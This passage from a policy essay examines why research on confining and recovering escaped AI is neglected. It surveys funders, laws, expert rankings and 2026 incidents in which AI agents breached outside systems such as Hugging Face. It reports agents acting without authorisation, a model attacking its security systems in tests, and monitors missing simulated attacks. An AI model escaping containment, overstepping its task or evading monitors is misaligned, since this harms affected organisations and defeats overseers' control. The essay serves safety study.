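None of these three sets of rules appears to require a developer to show that it could confine or recapture a superintelligence. The developer largely chooses how to reduce the risk of losing control, although a lawyer could argue that a general duty to reduce that risk requires strict confinement if that is necessary. The developer will probably choose evaluations and monitoring, which it needs anyway, before a container that would slow its work. Fines would do little to change this, since California's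 maximum is $1 million per violation.

Part of the gap may come from how the laws were developed. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Legislators who start from what companies already do will tend to leave out whatever the companies have left out.

Recovery has the same problem. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough. If the firms involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues also find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

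On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. Operators install it because outages cost them money, and it makes a data centre more valuable to every customer. It would also help a rogue AI running there.

### Where containment already pays

A company sometimes bears more than a small share of the harm its AI causes. If an AI agent breaks into another business, the victim can often find out whose agent it was and sue. Customers may leave, and governments may react. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* mentions that the White House issued a directive to AI firms to secure their systems after Anthropic's Claude had acted without authorisation on outside systems, including some US government websites.

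Suppose that better containment for present agents costs 50 and prevents break-ins that would do 100 of damage. If the company would pay 60 of this in compensation and lose another 20 in sales, containment saves it 80 and is worth buying. An escape can also interrupt the company's own work. OpenAI's September pause shows that interruptions can be expensive, so a container that prevents the next one has commercial value even if no outsider sues.

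Containment might also save money by replacing some monitoring, if monitoring is more expensive. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to a computing bill of 1,000, a container good enough to halve the monitoring would save 100. But OpenAI seems unlikely to replace monitoring with containment soon. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and for now it pays for both containment and monitoring.

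Liability works much less well for a superintelligence. A company can lose at most everything it owns. If it is worth $A$ and its AI does damage $H$, the share of the damage that a court could make it pay is at most

$$\frac{A}{H}$$

when $H$ is larger than $A$. A company worth $500 billion could pay for a break-in that cost $100 million. If its AI did $50 trillion of damage, it could pay only 1 per cent, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to order the payment. Liability therefore gives companies the strongest incentive to prevent the smaller harms. Insurance or a large deposit paid in advance could raise the company's share a little, but no private insurer could cover $50 trillion.

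Customers also give AI companies little reason to fund containment research. A business that uses an AI agent will pay for a sandbox that stops the agent from leaking company files. It has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would affect its competitors just as badly, especially if its own purchase hardly changes the probability of that disaster.

The people who run AI companies would presumably suffer from a loss of control like everyone else. This gives them a personal reason to fund containment, which is probably the best objection to treating them as sellers who consider only their own profits. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future by building it. But an executive who expects a rival to build an uncontained superintelligence within the year may conclude that building one first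 is safer than spending the year improving containment.

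## Why do grant-makers, governments and researchers choose other work?

Philanthropists and governments could pay for the containment research that companies have little reason to fund. Since 2025 they have put tens of millions of pounds into AI safety, mostly alignment, evaluations and AI control. Hardware confinement and recovery rarely appear in their calls for proposals, although several funders would have considered a proposal on either.

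When a funder has made no grants for containment research, it may not have asked for proposals, researchers may not have sent any, or the funder may have rejected the ones it received. Funders rarely publish the applications they reject, so outsiders can compare what a funder invited with what it paid for, but they can't see what else researchers proposed.

### What funders invited and what they paid for

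The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. Total support has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers at 466 institutions sent more than 800 applications to the first round, of which UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was about £450,000 if all £27 million went to these 60 projects.

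Confinement was within the scope of this call. One of the two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions "even when they may attempt" to. Better confinement would do that, and UK AISI also welcomed ideas not on its list. Recovery fits less obviously, though an applicant could have argued that stopping an escaped AI prevents its next dangerous action.

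UK AISI describes three of the funded projects. The non-profit LawZero is building an AI whose reasoning people can inspect, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and a group at Stanford is trying to make training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, a mathematical model of misalignment and a study of the data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences. None of the five concerns hardware or escaped AIs, but they are a small sample of the 60 funded projects. No one outside the fund knows how many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications were about containment.

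Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until recently, expected to spend about $40 million in 2025 on technical safety research in 21 areas. *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes these areas and marks eight as favourites. The favourites include AI control and research on whether models' written reasoning contains hidden messages, which is close to Lampson's covert channels. Neither hardware confinement nor recovery is among the 21. Open Philanthropy said it would fund some work outside the list but give the listed areas priority, so a containment researcher could be at a disadvantage.

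Open Philanthropy left out containment even though it had considered superintelligence. It asked for techniques that would still work on AIs far beyond human level, and it warned that control protocols might fail on such AIs. But the ambitious new approaches it wanted for superintelligence were all ways of aligning one, and it set a high bar even for those. It also said that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant as a ranking by importance. The omission is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy had compared containment with the other areas and found it worse.

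The same funder's call on AI governance closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists the security of model weights, incident reporting and threat modelling as examples of eligible work. A plan for recapturing an escaped AI could have qualified as policy development, though Coefficient Giving did not mention one. Its other 2026 calls were further from containment. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes a call for bringing new people into work on the risks of advanced AI, and Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another, worth $10–30 million, for health and wellbeing in a world with such AI.

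The AI Safety Fund received more than $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the 2016 containment paper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received over $5 million in one round. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents. Judging by their titles, none of the projects is about confinement or recovery. The closest may be Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents.

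Foresight Institute, a smaller American funder, came closer to funding hardware confinement. Its *Request for Proposals* on security technologies includes "provably secure architectures", which could help to confine an AI. However, the institute was shifting the programme's focus and expected to fund only a few exceptional projects in that round. Its grants range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, which would pay for a design but hardly for a new processor.

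The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. Roughly $29 million of this was for organisations working on AI, according to an outside estimate. The estimate groups organisations by cause, not research topic, so it does not show whether any of the money was for containment research.

| Programme | Size | Hardware confinement | Recovery |
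|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | In scope, absent from the five projects described | Arguably in scope, absent from the same five |
| Open Philanthropy, technical call | About $40 million | Not listed, but allowed | Not listed, but allowed |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | No fixed sum | Only weight security listed | Not listed, but could fit |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Not a theme, no such project title in the round | Not a theme, no such project title in the round |
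| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year | Secure architectures come close | Not among its focus areas |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | About $34 million | Unknown | Unknown |

ARIA, the British research agency, also backs the Alignment Project. It may be the public funder closest to confinement, because it works on Guaranteed-Safe AI. But a program that proves an AI's actions are safe checks only the AI's outputs, so somebody would still have to secure the machine it runs on.

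Most of these programmes allowed proposals on containment but did not ask for them. This matters more for a small field than for a large one, because when a call names a topic, researchers also learn that someone will pay for work on it.

### How a funder compares two fields

Many philanthropic funders judge a problem by its importance (how much good a solution would do), its tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). Coefficient Giving's technical safety team assesses possible grants in these terms, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a page by MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers. The team also approaches people to interest them in neglected work.

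A made-up example shows how neglectedness can outweigh a low chance of success. Suppose that success in containment and success in alignment would be worth the same. Alignment has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and containment only 1 per cent, but alignment is 100 times larger. Suppose too that returns fall in proportion to the size of a field, because the first researchers take the best projects. Then a pound does an amount of good proportional to the chance of success divided by the size of the field:

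$$\frac{\text{a pound for containment}}{\text{a pound for alignment}} = \frac{0.01/1}{0.10/100} = 10$$

An extra pound would do ten times more good in containment than in the other field. It would do equal good in both only if containment had a 0.1 per cent chance of working. A funder could therefore think containment very unlikely to work and still want to fund it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, however. Write $p$ for the chance of success, $V$ for its value and $N$ for the size of the field, with $c$ for containment and $a$ for alignment. Let $k$ measure how quickly returns fall as a field grows. The ratio is then

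$$\frac{p_c V_c}{p_a V_a}\left(\frac{N_a}{N_c}\right)^{k}$$

and the example sets $k = 1$. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Good done by a pound in containment, compared with alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times as much |
| Alignment is only 10 times larger | The same |
| Success in containment is worth a tenth as much, because it only delays an escape | The same |
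| Returns fall with the square root of field size ($k = 0.5$) | The same |
| Returns do not fall at all ($k = 0$) | A tenth as much |
| Alignment is only 10 times larger, and success in containment is worth a tenth as much | A tenth as much |

Each of these changes is plausible. The relative size of the fields depends on whether AI control counts as containment, and if ordinary cybersecurity counted too, containment might be the larger field. The value of successful containment depends on what people would do with the time it gave them.

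Progress in either containment or alignment helps only if the other fails. In the example, alignment has a 90 per cent chance of failing and containment a 99 per cent chance, which multiplies the value of progress in containment by 0.9 and in alignment by 0.99. This reduces the advantage of containment only from 10 times to about 9. The reduction would be much larger for a funder who gave alignment a 90 per cent chance of success.

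The assumption of falling returns may be wrong at the very beginning of a field. *Guillotine* calls for processors that nobody sells. If a prototype cost £20 million, a first grant of £1 million, the most that the Alignment Project gave, would pay for a more detailed design but not a machine to test. Returns would then rise until the field could afford its first machine. This problem is specific to hardware, so it would not hold back most studies of recovery.

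Containment's chance of success is the hardest number to settle. In this example, a funder who puts it at 1 per cent should favour containment and one who puts it at 0.05 per cent should favour alignment, but no experiment available today could show that either is wrong. Funders who call containment intractable may simply be guessing a lower chance of success than its advocates do.

### What experts said about priorities

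The most relevant survey is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

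O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each. The areas nearest to containment did unevenly:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 15 |
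| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 | 23 |
| Monitoring, threat detection and incident response | 3.86 | 3.71 | 7 | 33 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 | 34 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 | 58 |

The raters thought stopping a model from copying itself out was just as important as controlling untrusted models. The 43-place difference between the two comes entirely from tractability. This fits the idea that experts avoid confinement because they doubt a modest budget would achieve much, and counts against the idea that they think an escape unimportant.

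But with four raters, the exact rank means little. If one of them had scored the tractability of preventing self-copying one point higher, it would have tied for 52nd place. The 23rd place for isolation is also hard to interpret. That area includes confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and computations from outsiders, so the raters may have been thinking about preventing theft rather than containing the model.

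The survey's design probably disadvantaged containment. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had published on each area, which works badly for a subject with few publications. They left out broader governance, and none of their 105 areas is about recovering an AI after an escape. Under their threshold for a severe disaster, human extinction also counts the same as a very bad industrial accident, so work that mainly guards against the worst outcomes, including much alignment research, gets no extra credit.

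O'Brien and colleagues advised funders to spend up to $10 million on evaluations, oversight tools and tests of interacting agents in the first two years, and then to fund larger coordinated programmes on hard security problems and infrastructure. Some funders have since supported work of the first kind. Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, for example, offers grants of up to $1 million.

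A newer agenda rates something close to recovery more highly. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the security company Irregular summarises a 2026 paper it wrote with RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The experts placed incident response practices among the most cost-effective priorities. Many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out, and tended to need governments or deep technical research. Incident response here covers any AI security incident, from a stolen model to a manipulated agent, so the experts weren't necessarily endorsing plans to recapture a superintelligence.

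### Why researchers go elsewhere

Researchers can't test a box on a superintelligent AI, because none exists yet. They can test it on a current model. Suppose the box withstands 300 independent escape attempts. Because $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$, the researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of escape is below 1 per cent per attempt. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without an escape, and the result would still apply only to that model.

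Alignment researchers have no superintelligence to work with either, but if they make a current model more honest, they improve a product that people use and can publish a measurement that others can repeat. A containment researcher whose box holds a current model may have shown only that the model was too weak to get out. The definition of tractability in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues required "measurable" progress, and nine of the 15 highest-scoring areas emphasise evaluation, detection or monitoring.

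This may also make containment results harder to publish. A box that works produces no event to report, and a company whose box fails may want to keep the details secret. The obstacle should be smaller in computer security, where researchers regularly publish flaws in sandboxes and proposals for new hardware. There seems to be no study of how reviewers treat papers on containment, so this explanation rests mostly on how we would expect academic incentives to work.

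There is more evidence for the divide between AI safety and security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues found that many of the areas with a large gap between importance and tractability need work across hardware, software security and machine learning. Few people know all three well. Open Philanthropy's grant evaluators also favoured topics they already knew. A security engineer may never see the call for proposals, and an evaluator trained in machine learning may find it hard to judge a security proposal.

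Ordinary rules for good grant-making can make this worse. Coefficient Giving prefers research leaders with a track record and close ties to an established institution, and its call for governance proposals generally discouraged new organisations with broad aims. These are sensible ways to avoid wasting money, but a young researcher in a field without institutions will find it harder to meet them than one who joins an existing alignment group. A shortage of containment researchers can therefore prolong itself.

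AI control shows that a new field can overcome these obstacles. Redwood Research developed it with money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI later endorsed it. So funders were willing to pay for work on restraining an AI that might be hostile. Unlike hardware confinement of a superintelligence, AI control offered experiments that a small team could run on existing models.

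Many people in the AI safety community also seem to have regarded boxing as a settled question. In an online discussion from around the time OpenAI was experimenting with WebGPT, an early model that could browse the web, one participant recalled that people had mostly stopped discussing boxing after Yudkowsky's games. The participant wrote that nobody was pressing AI companies to box their models and that the community was too dismissive of partial solutions. Another participant disputed this account, saying that people broadly agreed boxing could not hold a steadily improving AI for long, but did not agree that it was pointless, since it might gain months or even years.

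Both descriptions could discourage research. If everyone agrees that a box will eventually fail, a young researcher may choose a problem that seems to have a permanent solution, even if colleagues would welcome a better temporary box. But two participants' memories are poor evidence of what a community believed, and they don't show that any funder rejected a proposal because of that belief.

### Funders may have chosen well

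The simplest rival explanation is that funders understand the case for containment and have judged correctly that other work does more good. Evaluations help with almost every decision about AI, including how strong containment has to be. AI control research uses existing models. Better alignment would still help after an AI leaves the laboratory, when containment no longer can. Security companies and chip makers also spend their own money on isolating computers, so a philanthropist who pays for the same work may add little.

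Neglect alone also does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". UK AISI had also asked for ways to stop hostile AIs, but it still did not make containment the centre of its programme.

Governments also want AI to be widely used, which gives them a reason to favour alignment research that has less to do with reducing risk. When the Alignment Project began in 2025, the British government said solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A country that wants businesses and hospitals to use AI gains more from an AI they can trust than from one confined to a sealed building. This interest resembles the companies', although the government also said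 it wanted to protect the public from the most serious risks.

The rival explanation is strongest for expensive confinement hardware, because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much in several areas of security, and the typical grant is much smaller. It is weaker for recovery research, which funders do not appear to have examined and dismissed. None seems to have published a comparison of recovery research with the work it chose instead, though Coefficient Giving's internal assessments might contain one.

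*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* describes a 2026 call that covers both preventing engineered biological threats and improving the response "should prevention fail". Coefficient Giving's AI calls contain no equivalent request for ways to respond after an AI escapes. People have stopped outbreaks before, while a superintelligence might defeat any response. That could justify the difference for superintelligence, but not for escaped AIs of about human level, which people might still be able to stop.

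## Have escapes by existing AI agents led to more containment research?

In 2026 AI agents from several companies reached outside systems without permission. One explanation for the neglect of containment is that nobody pays to prevent a harm they haven't seen. If that is right, these incidents should have brought money and researchers to the subject. If the incentive argument is right, companies will only repair the sandboxes they use now and do little about a superintelligence. The known responses up to December 2026 fit this narrower prediction better.

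### Who was affected

The Hindustan Times summarised the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI in late November. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) adds the case at Meta. Google also reported an incident, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They*, which gives no details.

| Date in 2026 | Whose AI | Who was affected | What followed |
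|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face rebuilt part of its infrastructure, and OpenAI paused some training |
| Disclosed July to September | Anthropic | Three organisations, and a third party in a fourth case | Anthropic paused some tests and training |
| July, reported 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests by UK AISI | People and projects online | UK AISI found no resulting harm |
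| Confirmed in August | Meta | One outside company | Meta acknowledged the breach |
| Reported by October | Google | Not named | Google disclosed the incident |
| Reported in October | Unnamed developers | Indian organisations | India's computer emergency team issued an advisory |
| Disclosed 18 November | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI published an account of the near miss |

Hugging Face suffered the most serious damage. It had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI.

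In the UK AISI case, unlike the others, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Containment failed without an escape, because the agents affected the world in ways nobody had allowed. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one case per 47,000 runs. Neither figure shows how often an AI would get out of a well-sealed box.

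Incidents were also common before July. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only about 8 per cent more than the previous peak in March. The summer's cases seem to have drawn attention mainly because they involved leading companies and identifiable victims.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI had already paused one model for safety reasons before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to the model, which was built for long tasks, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring and improving the model's alignment.

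OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was much larger but followed a similar course. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In the meantime, it strengthened the isolation of programs that run model-written code and separated risky work from the internet so that a single failure should not open a connection. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delay.

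According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, 40 days after OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. So the incident made OpenAI give up research time for containment, but only until its existing type of sandbox met a higher standard.

OpenAI also worked on the model's behaviour. It built tests modelled on the incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, never tried. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's alignment, but not about whether the containment could hold it, because Astra never tried to get out.

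In the most forward-looking part of its plan, OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It hopes that its safeguards will then improve as fast as the models they restrain. This might work for a while, but before relying on AI models to contain a superintelligence, OpenAI would need to know that it could trust them.

In September OpenAI paused some training again. Of the company's responses, the safety documentation it proposed that month is the most likely to lead to research on stronger boxes. If a regulator required the documentation to show that the box could hold the model in training, the developer would need better evidence for each more capable model. But a developer could instead rely on evidence that the model is aligned and leave the box as it is.

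Anthropic's response was similar to OpenAI's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in the tests where the incidents happened. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training.

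Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and asked unreleased models to try to break out, so that engineers could fix the weaknesses they found. Its testing partners must now do something similar before they begin testing, and must run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. This work is the closest to containment research that Anthropic reports. It tests the isolation against models slightly more capable than those the public can use, and Anthropic can repeat it with each new model. But it can't show how well the isolation would hold against an AI far more capable than any Anthropic has.

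### The engineers who moved before the incidents

Anthropic made the largest known transfer of staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this was not a response to the incidents. The company-wide effort began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed its first case. Some researchers also moved, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

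If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they did about 38 years of work in total. At the same rate, the 24 authors who have written on confinement and recovery would have done six. Much of the engineers' work was protecting model weights and customer data from human attackers rather than confinement, but the comparison still shows how quickly a company can find people for a problem it considers its own.

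Anthropic says its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. So a company can invest heavily before any visible harm, provided it expects to be the victim. This weakens lack of visible harm as an explanation for the shortage of containment research. Anthropic's effort did not cover the tests that outside partners ran, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

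### An alignment failure or a security failure?

People in AI safety mostly saw the incidents as an alignment crisis, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw them as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes this split and looks for a middle position. The essay concedes that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but warns that people must invest in better methods to keep up with more capable agents.

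The split may help explain why the incidents led to so little containment research. People who blame the model's goals will want more alignment research, while those who blame careless engineering will want companies to use existing tools, which takes money and discipline but little research. Both diagnoses can be right about the summer's incidents, but neither leads directly to the question of how to contain an AI that could escape even careful engineers using today's best tools.

 

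*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an August newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, is more pessimistic and predicts that capabilities will by default advance faster than efforts to improve model security. If so, companies that strengthen containment only after each incident will fall further behind.

### The October letter

On 13 October several hundred scientists published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the signatories. dpa-AFX counted 463 names from 34 countries, and by 19 October InfoCom counted 499. They made three recommendations:

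- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately, and should start by keeping the models behind an air gap.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise alignment and containment methods that allow models more access than an air gap does. It would also record containment failures.
- Developers should have to report such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

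NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the signatories also asked for more safety research and "more emphasis on containment technologies and procedures". Some of the best-known people in AI were asking for containment by name, which the grant-makers had not done in their calls. This gives students and funders who had thought boxing was no longer worth studying a reason to reconsider.

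However, the letter is about existing models that can hack, not superintelligence. The signatories called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. An air gap would correct such a lapse without new research. The second recommendation is more promising, because somebody would have to find out which methods are safe enough to replace the air gap, and a public record of failures would give researchers data that companies now keep private.

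Signing a letter also takes little effort, and the signatories do not control the budgets. The letter's reception was mixed. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

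Governments concentrated on present systems too. On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary practices, mainly for training and testing, to address "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent significantly oversteps its task or escapes oversight without being told to. According to *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* in The New Indian Express, India's computer emergency team asked developers to isolate their tests, stop any run that touches an outside system, and notify the victims. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a ban on selling models that fail safety and control tests, but such a ban would not restrain a model its developer was still testing.

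### Kill switches for agents

Some companies now sell products for stopping AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

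That claim is plausible for an agent that works inside a company's own systems and can do nothing without the company's passwords. A copy of an AI running on a stranger's server would not need them. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. It is also unclear whether Salesforce developed the product because of the incidents. On 24 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, India's central bank had already proposed that banks be able to deactivate their AI models, including by a kill switch.

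OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems. For now, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But testing the monitoring on a past incident probably overstates how well it works, because the engineers already knew what it had to catch.

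In November, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a cheaper measure, the stand-down drill. An organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are inactive. It should do this with agents that work as a team, because agents that obey individually may behave differently together. Any university could run such drills and publish the results, which would provide some of the missing data on whether a shutdown works.

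The kill switch has also become a political demand. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu took it up in August, just after more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The most ambitious version dates from 2024, when the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without valid authorisation. Such chips could in principle cut off an escaped AI on somebody else's computers, but only if all the countries with access to advanced chips agreed to build in the mechanism.

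A kill switch only helps if someone knows that a system needs to be stopped. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in December, argued that companies had locked their systems down quickly, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with AI.

The Indian cases support her, since none of the affected organisations appears to have noticed anything before the developers told the authorities. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same half in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. Businesses seem more confident than this evidence justifies. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the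 impact within minutes. A company that sells monitoring software ran the survey, so it had an interest in the second figure being low.

### Where the effort went

The next table sorts the main responses. It also includes OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August that asks for better protection of hospitals, water plants and other possible targets.

| Response | Repairs present sandboxes? | Studies how to confine far more capable AI? | Helps after an escape? |
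|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring | Yes | No | Partly, through faster shutdown |
| Anthropic's changes to its tests | Yes | Only for its next models | No |
| OpenAI's proposed safety documentation | Yes | Could lead to it | No |
| Air gaps by default (October letter) | Yes | No | No |
| An international body (October letter) | Yes | Could lead to it | Partly, through a record of failures |
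| American agencies' voluntary practices | Yes | No | Slightly, through a common definition |
| Indian advisory | Yes | No | Partly, by informing victims |
| Kill switches and stand-down drills | Partly | No | Yes, if the agent still depends on its operator |
| Letter on cyber defence | No | No | Partly, by protecting possible targets |

Seven of the nine responses fix existing sandboxes or the rules for using them. None of the nine is a research programme on confining a superintelligence, though two could lead to such a programme. The Institute for Security and Technology also has an initiative on the governance and oversight of AI that can improve itself, but the initiative may predate the incidents.

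The incidents did a little more to advance work on recovery, but only for agents that people can still switch off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could pause the models running in its own research clusters. It could not have paused a model that had copied itself onto other people's machines. The incidents therefore gave companies a reason to build faster off-switches, but gave nobody much practice at the harder task of recovering from a model that has spread this way. A few policy institutes had already sketched plans for that task.

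The incentive argument predicts this distribution. OpenAI lost research time and faced an investigation, so it paid for measures that should prevent the same losses next time. Visible harm clearly brought investment, but the investment went into preventing more harm of the same kind.

A defender of the other explanation could reply that the incidents were not a proper test of it, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence do any harm. This is fair, but it makes the explanation nearly impossible to test. If only an escaped superintelligence could persuade people to research containment, the research would probably begin too late to be useful.

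### Research takes longer than repairs

Five months is also a short time in which to start a field. A company can pause training in a day and announce it the next week, whereas a funder has to write a call, wait for proposals and assess them. Suppose the incidents had made containment popular enough for people to found two new groups a year, at random times. The chance that nobody founds one in the first five months is

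$$e^{-2 \times 5/12} \approx 43\%$$

and if each group needs three months of preparation before it announces anything, the chance of hearing about none rises to about 72 per cent. Even a complete absence of new groups by December would therefore be weak evidence that the incidents had failed to interest researchers.

Companies may also be doing more than they publish. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how AI companies think about scaling safely. That change could include work on much stronger containment systems, or it could mean more monitoring of the current ones.

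The repairs are consistent with both the incentive argument and the belief that a superintelligence would escape any containment, since a company that held this belief would still repair its current sandboxes. Grant-makers provide a better test because they have no agents to sell. If they request work on hardware confinement or recovery in their 2027 calls for proposals, visible harm probably did matter but took time to have an effect. If they still omit both after such a public series of failures, commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation.
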